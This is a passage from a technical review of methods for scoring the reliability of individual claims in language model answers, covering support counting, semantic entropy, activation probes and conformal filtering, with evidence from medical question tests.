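Support counting did as well as any other method. Entailment handled omissions best in all ten combinations of model and data set. On biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for contrasted entailment and 0.72 for non-contradiction. So omissions are informative, at least on these topics, because a model tends to repeat what it has learned well.

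The graph method is a more elaborate form of support counting. It splits every resampled answer into claims as well, merges the lists, and links each claim to the answers that entail it. A claim gets a high score if it is central in this network, for example because it appears in answers that share many other claims. The best graph score was within 0.01 of support counting in every combination, but the method needs about three times as many comparisons. With ten resampled answers, it also needs 31 extra language model calls, compared with 11 for support counting.

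The best claim scorer beat the best sentence scorer by 0.05 to 0.12 in each combination. The two tasks differ somewhat, since the researchers left subjective claims out of the claim test but kept all sentences in the sentence test. Still, the result makes sense, because a sentence in this data contained about five claims, and a single false one makes the whole sentence hard to score.

### Why the question-based scores did badly

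Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing on the science and geography questions, despite its success in 2024. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this largely to very small claims. One of their examples is the claim that Katherine Ryan, a comedian, "was an actor". A natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a writer and presenter, so the model can give several different correct answers, and this variation looks like uncertainty. A question narrow enough to have only one answer, such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", gives the answer away.

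Many medical claims turn into questions with several correct answers. "Metformin can cause nausea" becomes "What side effect can metformin cause?", and nausea, diarrhoea and a metallic taste are all correct. The method suits claims about maximum doses or the name of an antidote much better, because their questions usually have one right answer. It might therefore work for some claims in an answer and fail for others.

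The comparison also put the question-based method at a greater disadvantage than the original experiment did. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and asked six questions about each, while Bouchard and colleagues asked only one question per claim. More questions would probably have raised the scores, since Bakman and colleagues saw gains from asking five. But they would also have required more calls, and the question-based scorers already needed the most of any method, with 176 extra calls for 25 claims at one question each.

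### How much support counting achieves

An AUROC of 0.77 means that in 23 of 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, the false claim gets the higher score. Bouchard and colleagues also tested filtering out the claims with the lowest scores. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were true before filtering. Removing the lower-scoring half raised this to about 90%. For every 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 false ones and about 27 of the 72 true ones.

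They also tried several ways of combining claim scores into one score for the whole answer. A simple average worked best overall. Using only the lowest score in the answer reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This drop is partly a result of the test, which defined accuracy as the share of true claims, and that share is an average. The drop doesn't show that the lowest score is bad at identifying answers with at least one dangerous error, and the researchers note that the lowest score may suit high-risk uses better.

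The scores are more useful for ranking claims than for estimating probabilities. With support counting, a claim's score differed from the actual share of true claims at that score by an average of 0.10 to 0.17, so a score of 0.8 can't be taken as an 80% chance that the claim is true.

A few resampled answers are enough. Going from one to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. The entailment model is small. With ten resampled answers, it took roughly 20 seconds per answer on a single low-cost graphics card, excluding the time to generate the text.

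These results may not carry over to clinical answers. The science and geography requests covered only subjects with long Wikipedia articles. For both sets of requests, under the labelling prompt, a claim counted as unsupported whenever the article didn't mention it, much as in MedLFQA, so some "false" claims were probably true. The labels were fairly consistent, though. When GPT-4o relabelled samples of the claims, it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash at kappas of 0.78 to 0.84.

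### Questioning a claim apart from its context

Support counting can make false claims look well supported because each new word a model writes depends on the words before it. A false statement near the start of an answer can therefore shape everything that follows. If several resampled answers make the same early false statement, they will count as support for one another's false claims.

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, illustrate this with Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs racing cars. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography of him as an Irish architect, with an invented firm, an invented tower and two awards. All eleven claims in the biography were false. Three of the five sampled biographies supported the claim that he was an architect, so support counting gave it a score of 0.60. But when the researchers asked the model "What is Rory Byrne's profession?" separately, it answered "architect"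 once and "civil engineer" twice.

Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification or IUQ, combines both kinds of evidence. It first counts support in the usual way. It then turns each claim into as many as three questions and has the model answer each one three times without the earlier text. (In the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, the model still receives the text written so far, so it may continue a false story.) Next, the model estimates how strongly the new answers contradict the claim and the claims before it, from 0 for no contradiction to 1 for complete contradiction. A claim's *faithfulness* is 1 minus the average:

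F = 1 − (average contradiction)

For the claim that Byrne was an architect, the model rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a faithfulness of 0.17. The 0.5 is odd because that answer repeats the claim, and it shows that the rating step makes its own mistakes.

Finally, the method passes the penalty on to later claims. For the claim at position *i*, it computes

W = Σ (1 − F*ⱼ*) e^(−λ(*i* − *j*))

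where *j* runs over all claims up to and including *i*. An unfaithful claim raises the penalty *W* for the claims that follow it, and the effect fades with distance at a rate set by λ. The score then combines *W* with the amount of support. The published formula multiplies the two and calls the result uncertainty, which looks like a misprint, because a claim without any support would then have an uncertainty of zero. In the worked example, low support makes a claim more doubtful, as one would expect.

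The researchers tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 questions on other topics, with these average AUROCs:

| Method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Support counting | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Best earlier graph method | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The gain over support counting is about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on other topics. To find out where it comes from, the researchers checked the new answers against the claims that come after a claim instead of before it. If false starts explained the whole gain, this version shouldn't help. On biographies it averaged 0.846, so a little under half of the gain remained. Passing the penalty on to later claims added less than 0.01. The false-start explanation is plausible and has some support, but asking the model again in a different form seems to account for part of the improvement.

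The extra questions cost a lot. The researchers counted the tokens, or word fragments, that each stage used per question:

| Stage | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Sampling five answers | 1,331 |
| Splitting them into claims | 2,906 |
| Checking which answers support which claims | 135,597 |
| Writing questions (IUQ only) | 10,356 |
| Answering them (IUQ only) | 29,902 |
| Checking for contradictions (IUQ only) | 73,609 |

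Fan and colleagues report that IUQ adds 47.3% more tokens, but their baseline includes nearly 100,000 tokens for labelling claims against Wikipedia, which a system in daily use wouldn't do. Without the labelling, IUQ uses about 81% more tokens than support counting. Both totals cover all five sampled answers, and a system that scored only the answer it displayed would need roughly a fifth of the checking. Most of the computation in support counting here comes from using a large model to compare texts, which Bouchard and colleagues avoided by using a small entailment model.

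### Stronger models may be harder to score

All these methods work best when wrong answers vary. On biographies, the methods performed worst for GPT-4 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and for GPT-4o in the other two comparisons. Support counting had an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-4o in Bouchard and colleagues' tests and 0.73 in Fan and colleagues', where it ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 for the other models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also the most accurate models in the two studies that reported accuracy.

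This may be because better models make fewer random errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors are repeated. The evidence is thin. GPT-4o was not the weakest case on the other topics, and GPT-4's answers were so uniformly accurate that a correlation would have been hard to detect. But these studies used models from 2023 to 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. If the pattern is real, the published figures may overstate how well repetition exposes errors today.

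### Scores that use other evidence

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any evidence, because the model already produces them as it writes. A basic score averages the log-probabilities of the words that express a claim. This requires a provider that reveals the probabilities, and it mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A claim can score low because the probability is split between "lowers" and "reduces", even though both words describe the same effect. A refined version, *claim-conditioned probability*, is meant to count only alternatives that would change the meaning. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it had an average AUROC of 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on other topics, far below support counting. The usefulness of probabilities also depends on the model. When Bouchard and colleagues used them to score whole biographies, the correlation with accuracy was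 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.03 for both Gemini models.

*Stated confidence* requires only one short question per claim. Bouchard and colleagues had the models choose among six phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method did better than the question-based scorers but much worse than support counting, as the comparison table shows. A model can state as much confidence in an error as in a fact, as happened with the safety-critical errors in the radiology test.

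Prompt wording can also distort some scores. Bakman and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be confident and avoid hesitation, and gave GPT-4o-mini a similar instruction. Many scores became worse at identifying errors, especially probability-based scores on GPT-4o-mini. Scores that compare repeated answers were less affected. A patient who writes "just give me a straight answer" might have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test such messages.

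A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and predicts whether an answer is correct. It requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples for training. Once trained, it adds almost no computation. Unlike a score based on disagreement, it could in principle detect an error that the model repeats every time, if such errors produce a recognisable pattern in the activations. But the probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained had an average AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. It did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets, so a probe trained on exam questions may fail on patients' messages.

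Retrieved passages provide evidence from outside the model. A search program finds passages in textbooks, guidelines or journals, and a second model judges whether they support the claim. This can expose a consistent error, such as a dose that the model always gets wrong. But a low score may only mean that the search missed the right passage, which was a common problem in the MedScore tests. Advice that doctors have abandoned can also get a high score if the search finds outdated guidelines.

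The table compares the families for an answer with twenty claims. Costs are in addition to writing the answer and splitting it into claims.

| Family | Access required | Cost per answer | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy on new questions | Text output only | About 400 short calls with six questions per claim | Errors the model repeats; true claims whose question has several right answers |
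| Support counting | Text output only | Five more answers and 100 comparisons by a small model | Errors the model repeats; true claims it rarely mentions |
| Graph of claims and answers | Text output only | Five more answers, ten calls to split and merge their claims, and about 300 comparisons | Same as support counting |
| IUQ | Text output only | About 1.8 times the tokens of support counting | Errors the model repeats even when questioned separately |
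| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Almost nothing | Confident errors; hesitation over wording |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | Twenty short calls | Confident errors |
| Probe on activations | The model's internals and labelled training examples | Almost nothing after training | Questions unlike those in the training set |
| Retrieved passages | A searchable medical collection | Twenty searches and twenty checks | Missing or outdated passages |

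## How well uncertainty scores catch errors in clinical answers

Most of the evidence on uncertainty scores comes from biographies and general knowledge. Researchers have also tested the scores on medical questions, but nearly always by scoring one short answer or one chosen option per question, which is easier than finding the false claim in a paragraph. One study scored parts of long health answers, and semantic entropy did much worse on these than on short answers. None of these tests covers errors of omission, because a score can only apply to something the answer contains.

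### Short answers to obstetrics questions

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,644 questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers rewrote them to need a short free-text answer, and GPT-4o answered each one ten times. It got about half of the questions right.

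GPT-4o also judged whether its answers matched the official ones. Using these judgments as labels, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a score that rises as the average probability of an answer's words falls. The AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.77 for Part One of the examination, which mostly tests recall, and 0.73 for Part Two, which has more clinical reasoning. When GPT-4o sorted the questions by type instead, the AUROC was 0.77 for reasoning questions and 0.74 for the others, so there is no clear sign here that reasoning errors are harder to catch. For answers of more than 60 characters, roughly the length of one claim, the AUROC was 0.73.

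Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions. Measured against their labels, the AUROC for semantic entropy rose to 0.97. They also found that GPT-4o had grouped the replies correctly by meaning for only 30% of the questions, which seems hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect score.

Part of the explanation is that the specialists applied a strict standard. A question passed only if every group had its own meaning and every reply was in the right group, so one misplaced reply out of ten meant failure. A grouping that fails this standard can still give a useful entropy. Suppose ten replies have four meanings, in groups of four, three, two and one, which gives an entropy of 1.28 nats. If the model wrongly merges the two smallest groups, the entropy falls to 1.09 nats, which still indicates a lot of doubt.

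The rest of the explanation is that the specialists rarely accepted an answer unless all ten replies formed one group. They accepted 90% of answers when there was one group, but only 11% of the larger group's answers when there were two, and almost none when there were more. Nearly all the answers they accepted therefore had an entropy of zero, which pushes the AUROC close to 1. GPT-4o was more lenient, accepting 32% of the answers with two groups and 25% of those with three.

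The 0.97 may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the specialists saw the groups while they judged, and they may have rejected a group because it mixed several meanings. A grouping mistake would then look like an error that the score had caught. Second, they seem to have judged groups and single replies by different standards. When all ten replies formed one group, they accepted the group 90% of the time but accepted the group's lowest-perplexity reply only 57% of the time.

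The 0.76 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong whenever two groups tied for largest. Ties happen mostly when replies are scattered, so this rule itself links high entropy to error. It is still the more reliable figure, because it is based on far more questions and on labels assigned without knowledge of the groups.

The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), reports the same three AUROCs but a total of 1,670 questions. The preprint's totals for knowledge and reasoning questions add up to 1,670, so the new total looks like a corrected count rather than the result of a new experiment.

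### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple choice removes the grouping problem, because a program can read the model's answer from a single letter. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. They compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. Stated confidence was typically 90 or more out of 100, whether the answer was right or wrong, and its AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The letter's probability had a much higher AUROC, ranging from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

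This result is unlikely to hold for claims. Uncertainty about wording probably made perplexity so weak on the obstetrics questions, and it would also affect the probability of a claim, but not that of a single answer letter.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked how much the scores vary between areas of medicine. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and the researchers computed semantic entropy from the spread of its choices. Semantic entropy did best overall among the scores they compared, but its quality varied a good deal. They printed exact figures by specialty for three OpenAI models, two of which appear here:

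| Specialty | Questions | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC | GPT-4o-mini AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 94% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Cardiology | 145 | 89% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Occupational therapy | 189 | 89% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Biomedical engineering | 143 | 89% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Infectious diseases | 145 | 89% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Neurology | 145 | 88% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
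| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gastroenterology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Speech-language pathology | 130 | 31% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The order of the specialties is uncertain because GPT-4.1 got only about 15 cardiology questions and six or seven clinical psychology questions wrong, so a few different errors could change these figures considerably. The last row may not be evidence about the uncertainty score at all. Every model, from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, got about 30% of the speech-language questions right, although those two models got 48% and 89% right in cardiology. A faulty answer key would explain that pattern better than a hard subject would.

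The models were least accurate on questions about procedures and operations and most accurate on definitions, and entropy separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types of question. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, was the most accurate of the open models on procedures, but it had the worst separation there of the seven models compared by question type. A long answer often mixes a definition, a diagnosis and a treatment, so the same uncertainty score may work well on one sentence and poorly on the next.

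These tests give mixed results on whether uncertainty scores catch errors less well in stronger models. In Testoni and Calixto's main runs, the smallest and least accurate model had the highest AUROC, and the OpenAI models sometimes did worse than small open ones. But Bentegeac and colleagues found that letter probabilities predicted errors better in more accurate models.

Testoni and Calixto also tested a score for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They counted the tokens, questions and occurrences of "Wait" in this text, then trained a simple regression to predict correctness from the three counts. On the more common specialties, its AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy. The regression takes less compute because it needs one answer, while semantic entropy needs ten, but it gives only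 one score for the whole answer. Applying it to individual claims would require a way to tell which claim each "Wait" refers to.

### Radiology questions

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, measured the effect of declining to answer uncertain questions. They used 706 medical images, each paired with a short-answer question, with 500 from the public test set VQA-Med 2019 and 206 from routine clinical practice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times for the entropy calculation and once more, at a low-randomness setting, for the final answer. A medical student graded the final answers and passed uncertain cases to two radiologists.

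The researchers computed entropy with base-10 logarithms, so the highest possible value for 15 replies was 1.18. They tried two cut-offs:

| Questions answered | GPT-4o: rejected | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4.1: rejected | GPT-4.1: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 51.7% | 0% | 54.8% |
| Entropy up to 0.6 | 29% | 65.9% | 11% | 60.4% |
| Entropy up to 0.3 | 53% | 76.3% | 29% | 68.3% |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones, which are probably misprints. The paper gives 62.9% for GPT-4o at the looser cut-off and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter one, but its results for the two image sets add up to 65.9% and 68.3%. Those totals also match the reported gains of 14.2 and 13.5 percentage points.

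The gains are large, but on VQA-Med most of them came from dropping hard questions about abnormalities. The set has 125 questions of each of four types. GPT-4.1 got 76% to 83% right when asked about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ, but only 13% right when asked what was abnormal. The stricter filter kept 342 of the 375 easier questions and only 31 of the 125 about abnormalities. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, filtering would have raised GPT-4.1's score from 63.2% to 74.4%. The actual score after filtering was 76.1%. So about 11 of the 13 points came from answering fewer abnormality questions, and only about 2 from telling right answers from wrong ones within a type. For GPT-4o, the change in the mix of questions accounts for about 14 of 20 points.

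A claim filter could lower its error rate in the same way. If a model is often unsure about doses, removing most of the dose claims will make the remaining text more accurate, even if the score doesn't separate right doses from wrong ones. The patient would then lose correct dose information too.

The abnormality questions also show how often consistent answers can be wrong. Of the 31 that GPT-4.1 still answered after the stricter filter, it got 3 right. Not all of the wrong answers were unanimous, because the cut-off of 0.3 lets through a question whose 15 replies split nine to six between two meanings. But some errors do have an entropy of zero, as when GPT-4o wrongly described a scan as a "Noncontrast MRI" in all 15 replies.

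### Long health answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested scores on HealthBench, a collection of health questions that call for long replies. Instead of whole claims, they scored *entities*, which are specific details such as names, dates or citations. They wanted to catch invented entities while the model was still writing.

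Their main tool was a probe on the model's activations. For each token, a linear probe computes

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

where **h** is the list of activations at one layer, **w** and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest value among its tokens. A stronger version also trains small adapters inside the model, which can slightly change what the model writes. The training data consisted of about 25,000 answers, mostly long texts on general topics, and none came from HealthBench.

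These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of false entities that each score caught in health answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones:

| Score | Trivia, short answers | Health, long answers | False entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.98 | 0.91 | 71% |

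Semantic entropy's score for catching errors fell from 0.81 on trivia to 0.60 on long health answers, not far above guessing. The score also fell to 0.71 on long answers about general topics, so length seems to account for much of the drop, although trivia and health answers differ in other ways too. The examination results above therefore probably overstate how well semantic entropy would work on a chatbot's reply to a patient.

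The probes performed far better. Farquhar and colleagues' earlier probe had done worse than semantic entropy, and the training text may explain part of the difference. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long text.

The labels are a weak point. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not, and the researchers counted "insufficient information" as false. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In texts with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers trained the probes on some of Claude's labels and tested them on others, so part of the probes' advantage over semantic entropy may come from reproducing Claude's labelling tendencies.

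An entity score can also miss a false claim whose entities are all real. "Most people gain weight on metformin" names a real drug and a real side effect of other drugs, and only the link between them is wrong. The researchers acknowledge this limit, although their labels sometimes covered longer phrases when Claude could not trace an error to one entity. They also consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. In a test on short factual questions, reducing wrong answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the right ones.

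Commercial providers rarely give the access that a probe requires, but a probe on an open model might be able to score the commercial model's text instead. Probes trained on one open model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when scoring another open model's answers, although they did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones.

### Errors that a model repeats

Scores based on disagreement miss errors that a model repeats, and such errors have several causes in medicine.

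Medical guidance changes, but old texts stay in the training data. Until 2016, the US label for metformin ruled out patients whose blood creatinine was above a fixed level. It now uses an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, which allows some of those patients to take the drug. A model that learned mainly from older texts could give the old creatinine rule every time.

A model can also learn a common misconception from the many pages that repeat it. For example, many people believe that metformin damages the kidneys, when the real concern is that failing kidneys clear the drug too slowly. Making a model larger may not fix this by itself. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models did worse on a test of common misconceptions because they imitated the misconceptions more. None of the medical studies here measured how scores respond to outdated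 guidance or shared misconceptions, so the size of this problem in clinical answers is unknown.

More evidence exists about a third cause, inflexible reasoning. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but according to the case notes the patient was born without a brain. In another, a patient with amputated limbs has a doubtful blood pressure reading. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist.

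Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. The researchers ran each question 15 times and measured confidence by how often the runs agreed. All the leading models were overconfident, in that their answers agreed more often than they were correct, and smaller models were worse. Most of the physicians missed 20 of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered eight of those correctly in at most 4 of its 15 runs, and nine correctly in at least 11.

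The design of the test probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always picks its most likely word. They varied the runs only by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Replies to such similar prompts will tend to agree, whether right or wrong. Penny-Dimri and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 and the AUROC for semantic entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.71. The test's questions are also deliberately unusual, and the researchers did not report an AUROC. The test shows that models can repeat reasoning errors, but not how often a well-sampled score would miss those errors in ordinary practice.

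Repetition can also start within an answer. Chakrabarti, writing in July 2026, examined what happens after a model makes its first false claim in a long text. The analysis compares the model with a stronger one. If the model gives a possible next token the probability p_M and the stronger model gives it p_O, their disagreement is

δ = log p_M − log p_O

and, averaged over the tokens the model might choose,

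E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The first term is the square of the average gap between the models, and the second is the variance of that gap across possible tokens. Calculating the variance requires p_O, so no score built only from the model's own output can measure it directly. In the experiments, the model's own uncertainty rose at the start of a false claim and fell halfway back within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall as far.

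Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy on false claims written by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The first false claim in a run had higher entropy on average than the false claims directly after it. For the largest model, the average was 0.255 nats for first claims and 0.167 for later ones, a drop of 34%. The drop was at least 28% for each of the other three. There were 2,858 first claims and 10,900 later ones.

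The paper calls this blindness, which is a stronger word than its figures support. Semantic entropy still indicated some uncertainty about the later claims, and the comparison includes only false claims, so it doesn't show how many of them would have ranked as more certain than true ones. The models were small, the texts were not medical, and a Claude model with web search supplied the labels. But the result fits the case of Rory Byrne, where separate questioning cast doubt on an invented career. Separate questioning won't help with the outdated metformin rule, because the model would give it in any context. Only an outside source, such as a current guideline, is likely to expose that error.

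### What a flag is worth

An AUROC doesn't say how many flags will be right, because that also depends on how common errors are. As an illustration, suppose a clinician receives answers that contain 1,000 claims, of which 10% are false. A score flags 70% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. It then produces

0.70 × 100 + 0.20 × 900 = 70 + 180 = 250 flags

Only 70 of the 250 flags, or 28%, point to a real error. Most flags are wrong because true claims outnumber false ones by nine to one, not because the score is especially bad. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, the shares of false and true claims flagged correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83, higher than semantic entropy reached on the obstetrics questions.

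Removing the flagged claims leaves 750, of which 30 are false, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4%. An answer that began with twenty claims would keep fifteen on average. If errors are independent, the probability that all fifteen are true is 0.96¹⁵, or about 54%, compared with 21% for fifteen unfiltered claims. Nearly half of the filtered answers would still contain an error.

The same calculation works with the detection rates that Obeso and colleagues measured on health answers. They apply to entities, so the last two rows are only a rough guide to claims:

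| Score | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | Errors among kept claims | Fifteen kept claims all true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | – | 10% | 21% |
| Illustration | 70 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 28% | 4.0% | 54% |
| Semantic entropy | 26 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 22% | 8.4% | 27% |
| Probe with adapters | 71 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 44% | 3.5% | 59% |

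Bentegeac and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-4o. At the best cut-off for letter probabilities, the score flagged 87% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. About a third of the flagged answers were wrong, and 98% of the unflagged answers were right. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same questions they used to test it, so the score would probably perform slightly worse on new questions.

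The false claims that escape a filter are the ones with high confidence scores, so errors that the model repeats will be overrepresented among them. In the illustration, a clinician who reviews the claims from lowest score to highest would reach the 30 missed errors last, if at all.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest model in the medical tests was GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025 and tested in the radiology study published in February 2026. Current models probably make fewer false claims, so each flag would be less likely to be right. If only 2% of the 1,000 claims were false and the score worked as well as before, it would flag 210 claims, and 14 of those would be false.

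## Setting a removal threshold with a statistical guarantee

A confidence score ranks the claims in an answer, but a filter also needs a threshold below which it removes them. Keeping every claim that scores above 0.9 doesn't ensure that about 90% of them are true, because the scores are poor estimates of probability, and a score of 0.9 can mean quite different things under different scoring methods.

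*Conformal filtering* avoids this problem by setting the threshold from past answers with labelled claims. For each answer, it calculates how strict the filter would have had to be to remove every false claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method by adapting conformal prediction, a general statistical technique for giving a model's output a guaranteed error rate.

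The user first chooses an acceptable failure rate, α. The *guarantee level*, 1 − α, is the guaranteed minimum probability that a filtered answer contains no claim labelled false. A clinic that sends out fifty filtered answers a day at a 90% level should expect, on average, up to five a day to contain a false claim.

### From labelled answers to a threshold

The labelled answers form the *calibration set*. They should come from the same model, splitter and scorer that the system will use on new questions. With *n* calibration answers, the method has four steps:

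1. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. The filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, so this is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim. If the answer has no false claims, use 0.
2. Sort these *n* numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Compute *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the *k*-th smallest number as the threshold for every new answer. If *k* is larger than *n*, no such number exists, and the filter removes everything.

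Step 1 requires only one number per answer, so a physician could save labelling work by reading an answer's claims from the highest score to the lowest and stopping at the first false one. However, these partial labels would be of little use for calibrating a different score later.

### An example with nine answers

Suppose a calibration set has nine answers, and their highest-scoring false claims score

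0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.91

The first answer has no false claims. The thresholds are then:

| Guarantee level | (*n* + 1)(1 − α) | *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 7 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 10 | None; the filter removes every claim |

Now suppose the metformin answer is the next one to arrive, and its ten claims have these invented scores:

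| Claim | Score | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes | 0.97 | Kept | Kept |
| Nausea and diarrhoea often occur in the first weeks | 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
| It works mainly by reducing the glucose that the liver releases | 0.93 | Kept | Kept |
| People with severe kidney disease should not take it | 0.90 | Kept | Removed |
| Taking it with food eases nausea and diarrhoea | 0.88 | Kept | Removed |
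| On its own, it rarely causes low blood sugar | 0.86 | Kept | Removed |
| Heavy drinking raises the risk of lactic acidosis | 0.83 | Kept | Removed |
| Years of use can lower vitamin B12 | 0.70 | Removed | Removed |
| The dose can go up to 5 grams a day (false) | 0.61 | Removed | Removed |
| Most people gain weight on it (false) | 0.34 | Removed | Removed |

At 80%, the filter removes both errors and loses one true claim. At 90%, it loses four more true claims, including the kidney warning, with no benefit, because both errors were already gone. Both thresholds count as successes because the method only checks whether a false claim remains and assumes that removing a claim never does harm. At 70%, the dose claim would stay in the answer and the filter would fail.

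### Why the guarantee holds

The proof makes one assumption, that the new answer and the nine calibration answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the ten answers was equally likely. It is as if someone wrote each answer's number from step 1 on a card, shuffled the ten cards, dealt nine face up as the calibration set and left the tenth face down as the new answer. The hidden number is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest.

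At the 80% level, the threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine visible numbers. If the hidden number is among the eight smallest of all ten, at most seven visible numbers are smaller than it, so the threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer. If the hidden number is one of the two largest, the threshold is too low and a false claim gets through. The hidden number is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so the probability of removing every false claim is 80%.

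The same argument works for any calibration set. The probability of success is *k*/(*n* + 1), and rounding up in step 3 ensures this is at least 1 − α. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that, when there are no ties, the probability exceeds 1 − α by no more than 1/(*n* + 1).

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new answer, which has a one in ten chance of containing a false claim that scores higher than any in the nine past answers. Because of that chance, a threshold of 0.91 supports only a 90% level, even though it removes every false claim from the past answers. Without the "+ 1", someone who wanted a 95% level might choose 0.91.

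Ties matter because counting support across five resampled answers can produce only a few different scores. The filter described here removes any claim that scores exactly at the threshold, so ties can only make it stricter than the guarantee requires. Mohri and Hashimoto used a filter that keeps such claims, so they separated tied scores using GPT-4's stated confidence and a little random noise.

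The proof does not depend on the quality of the score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee of conformal prediction in general holds even if the scores are random noise, but the output may then be useless, which for a claim filter means that almost no claims are left.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new answer are equally likely to have come in any order. If a clinic calibrates on exam questions and then filters replies to patients' messages, that assumption fails and the guaranteed level may not hold.

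### How many labelled answers it takes

The 95% level failed in the example because *k* was larger than *n*. A usable threshold requires

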